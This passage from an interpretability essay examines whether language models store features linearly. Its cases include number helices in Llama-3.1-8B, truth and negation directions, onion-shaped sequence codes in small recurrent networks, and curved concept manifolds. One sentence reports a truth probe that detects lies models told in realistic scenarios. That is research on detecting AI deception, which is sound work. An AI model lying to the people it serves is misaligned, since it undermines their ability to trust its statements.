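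The digit and helix descriptions both count as linear, and they partly overlap. The last digit of n is equivalent to n's position on the circle with period 10, and a linear probe can read the digit from that position. A probe's success on the last digit therefore supports both descriptions.

The two accounts differ on the tens digit. If the tens digit has its own circle, 30 and 39 share a point on it and 40 has a different one. On a circle with period 100, 39 is right next to 40 and nine steps from 30. The periods of 20 and 50 are also hard to explain with separate digits. A number's place on the circle with period 20, for example, depends on both its last digit and whether its tens digit is odd.

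This favours the helix for sums in Llama-3.1-8B. It doesn't refute Levy and Geva, because a model could store the numbers it reads by digit and the sums it computes by period. Editing an input number's position on the tens circle would be a more direct test.

Replacing the size label was a discovery, because both new descriptions led to interventions that a size-only account gave no reason to expect. But the competition between them shows that linearity doesn't single out one label. If two labels are both linear, we have to look for inputs or edits where they predict different results.

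The helix also separates a linear representation from a linear computation. To add two angles, a model has to multiply, because

cos(A + B) = cos A · cos B − sin A · sin B.

Each neuron in layer 18 multiplies two weighted sums of the activation. On the questions about dates and times, about 17 of the 28 neurons use one sum to read the starting point and the other to read the number of steps. The inputs and the result can all be linear even though the step between them is nonlinear.

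### Truth and negation

Several researchers have trained linear probes to tell whether a language model is processing a true or false statement. Some of these probes did well on statements like "Paris is in France" but failed on negated ones like "Paris is not in France". This might suggest that models have no general representation of truth, or that they have one that isn't linear.

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained the failure with two directions instead of one. Let r be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one. Let p, the polarity, be +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. Leaving out everything else in the activation, their model is

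h = r·g + r·p·q,

where g is a general truth direction and q is a direction whose meaning depends on polarity.

For these simple statements, the product r·p is +1 if the claim is true once any negation is removed, and −1 if it is false. For example, "Paris is not in France" is false and negated, so r and p are both −1 and their product is +1, which matches the truth of "Paris is in France".

On affirmative statements, p is 1 and h = r·(g + q), so a probe might well learn the direction g + q. On negated statements, h = r·(g − q). If we apply the same probe there, the score is

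r·(g + q)·(g − q) = r·(|g|² − |q|²).

If g and q are equally long, the score is zero and the probe performs at chance. If q is longer, the probe labels nearly everything the wrong way round. A probe that measures along g and is unaffected by q works on both kinds of statement.

Truth and polarity have the same algebra as colour and turn, since their product, r·p, is their XOR. But Othello-GPT stores ownership and turn but not their product, colour, so no linear probe can read colour on both players' turns. The language models store both truth and its product with polarity, so a linear probe for truth works once its training data includes both affirmative and negated statements.

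The original label, "true", was fine. On affirmative statements, r and r·p are the same label, just as "black" and "mine" are on black's turns. Training only on those statements therefore couldn't determine which of the two a probe learned.

If the account is right, a probe that allows for polarity should also work on new topics and in other models. Bürger and colleagues found the two-dimensional structure in four models, from the Gemma, LLaMA and Mistral families. Their classifier was 94% accurate both at separating true statements from false ones and at detecting lies that models told in more realistic scenarios. This is good evidence that truth is linearly readable in these models, but weaker evidence that the models use it.

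This is the least troublesome case for the linear representation hypothesis. The second variable explains why the old probes failed, and nobody had to drop the old label or broaden the definition of "linear".

### Sequences stored by size

The hardest case to relabel comes from small recurrent networks. A recurrent network reads its input one token at a time and stores all its information about earlier tokens in a single activation, which it updates at each step. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Potts and colleagues (2024) trained such networks to read a sequence of tokens and then repeat it.

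The natural label is the token at each position. If the hypothesis held, the token at each position would have its own subspace. The larger networks, with activations of 128 numbers or more, learned such subspaces. The researchers couldn't find them in the smallest networks, with activations of 48 or 64 numbers. They also tried relabelling the features as pairs of neighbouring tokens, but that didn't work for the smallest networks either.

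The researchers succeeded when they instead assumed that the positions share the same directions and differ in scale. The direction encodes the token, and the order of magnitude encodes its position in the sequence. They call this an onion because a token at one scale surrounds the tokens at smaller scales.

A toy version with two tokens, A = +1 and B = −1, needs only one direction. Let the first token count fully and the second one-tenth as much:

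h = x₁ + 0.1·x₂.

| Sequence | h |
|---|---|
| A A | 1.1 |
| A B | 0.9 |
| B A | −0.9 |
| B B | −1.1 |

The sign of h gives the first token, so a linear probe can read it. From the highest value of h to the lowest, the second token goes A, B, A, B. No single threshold separates the As from the Bs, so a linear probe fails. A network can still recover the second token by subtracting the first token's contribution from h and taking the sign of the remainder.

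Storage in the toy version is linear in a narrow sense, because the formula for h is a weighted sum. But the hypothesis gives each feature its own direction, and here two features share one. Olah's restatement, in which a vector's length gives a feature's intensity, doesn't fit either, because a small A in the toy network is an A in a different place from a large A, not a weaker version of it.

The easiest relabelling is to define a variable y = x₁ + 0.1·x₂. It is linear by construction, and we can calculate it from the sequence without looking at the network, so it isn't as empty as a label defined from the activations. But it only restates the onion formula. A person who knew y would still have to peel off one token at a time to recover the sequence. The network has to do the same, because its task is to output the tokens separately.

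One could also use the whole sequence as the label. In the toy version, a linear probe with a constant for each answer can distinguish the four sequences. But with ten tokens and nine positions, the probe needs a separate row of weights for each of the billion possible sequences. The labels also no longer show when two sequences have the same third token.

A better attempt would follow the Othello case, where "mine" is defined relative to whose turn it is. We could similarly define a token relative to the network's progress, as the token due next. Suppose that, after each output, the toy network subtracts the token it has just produced and multiplies the rest by ten. The next token is then always the largest, and one linear probe can read it at every step. This label gives us a testable prediction that the same probe weights should work throughout the output phase.

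But even if that prediction came true, it would cover only one token at a time. The activation still contains the others, which the network will use later. Csordás and colleagues replaced tokens at particular positions by learning each position's scale and editing the activation at that scale. These other tokens therefore affect what the network does, and "next token" doesn't describe them.

These networks are a counterexample to the strong form of the hypothesis, as Csordás and colleagues say. It is less clear how much this matters for other networks. They found only the onion solution in networks that were short of space, while bigger networks had room for separate subspaces. They also found that the linear representations in the bigger networks were compatible with onion-based mechanisms. Large language models have far more dimensions than these networks, but also far more to store.

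### Has anyone found a nonlinear variable in a pretrained language model?

In August 2025, Geiger and colleagues wrote that there was no known example of a pretrained large language model representing a causal variable nonlinearly. A causal variable is one the model uses, so changing it changes the output in the expected way. The researchers knew about the onions and the weekday circles, but the onions came from small networks trained for one task, and they counted the circles as multi-dimensional and linear.

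In 2026, Sutter and colleagues cited growing evidence that models' representations may go beyond the linear representation hypothesis. They included three papers from the same year that might provide the missing example.

*Arithmetic in the Wild* doesn't yield to relabelling. Feucht and colleagues found their variables with distributed alignment search, which looks for a linear subspace that can be swapped between two runs. Just before the neurons of layer 18 add, swapping a subspace of at most eight dimensions changed the starting month or weekday as predicted more than 95% of the time. We can infer little from this about how the weekdays are arranged, because an eight-dimensional subspace can hold seven of them in any arrangement. The result does mean that the variable is linear in the sense that Geiger and colleagues allowed for the circles.

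Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, make a stronger case against straight lines. They averaged Llama 3.1 8B's activations for each weekday, month, letter and age, and drew a smooth curve through the averages. Then they moved the activation from one value to another, either along the curve or in a straight line. Along the curve, the model's answer passed through the values in between, such as Tuesday and Wednesday on the way from Monday to Thursday. On the straight path, probability jumped between values that aren't neighbours, and sometimes went to unrelated words. The curved path was on average 2.8 times better on a measure of how far the outputs strayed from ones the model produces naturally.

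This is because a straight path from January to July goes through the centre of the circle, where x and y are both zero and no month is closer than any other. That is a good reason not to steer by adding more and more of one vector. But the circle lies in a plane, and a linear probe can still read x and y. Wurgaft and colleagues also note that all their experiments change the model's output directly, and that they haven't yet manipulated intermediate variables. The kind of example Geiger and colleagues had in mind would most likely be an intermediate variable.

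Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) generalise from circles to many kinds of curved surface in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* In Llama 3.1 8B, for instance, colours lie on a bowl-shaped surface, with hue running around it. They model an activation as a sum of points, one from each of a few such surfaces, and each surface lies within its own low-dimensional flat subspace. A feature with a single direction is the special case where the surface is a ray. They use this as a model to reason with and don't claim that networks satisfy it.

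Bhalla and colleagues regard these surfaces as outside the scope of the hypothesis, which is right if a feature has to be a single direction. Under Olah's version, the answer depends on how we describe the feature, as much as it did for Othello. Addition still holds, because the activation is still a sum. Scaling fails if we treat temperature as an intensity, because the vector for "hot" isn't just a longer version of the vector for "cold". If we treat temperature as a position on a curve, nothing has to scale.

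The flat subspaces must also have few dimensions for the model to be informative, because any n points fit into n − 1 dimensions. It is a real finding that the twelve months fit into two dimensions, when eleven would always be enough.

The three papers therefore show curved features in several dimensions, but no causal variable that resists linear readout as the onion's inner tokens do. A more serious candidate is the "carry the one" variable from Sutter and colleagues' experiments on Llama-3.1-8B. The linear maps that seemed to find it had probably combined two unrelated directions. A further check supports this suspicion, because the same kind of map could make the supposed carry change the answer by any whole number from 1 to 9, with at least 96.6% accuracy, though a real carry should change it only by ten. Sutter and colleagues leave open the possibility that the model stores a carry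 nonlinearly.

The model may also have no carry at all. Feucht and colleagues studied the same model and describe a mechanism that adds the two numbers on several circles at once. On the circle with period 100, 27 and 64 give 91 by adding angles, and nothing has to move from the units to the tens. "Carry" would then be a label borrowed from school arithmetic, much as "black" and "white" came from watching the game. This is only a guess, but one can test it. If the model computes the sum on these circles, holding them fixed should stop any edit to a supposed carry variable from changing the answer.

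These papers don't refute the 2025 statement, though partly because few experiments could have. As Csordás and colleagues point out, the usual causal methods intervene only on linear representations. Using unrestricted maps instead wouldn't solve the problem, because they can find any variable in almost any network. The onion experiments suggest a middle course of specifying a nonlinear code with only a few adjustable numbers, such as one scale per position, and testing whether edits based on it work on sequences not used to fit it.
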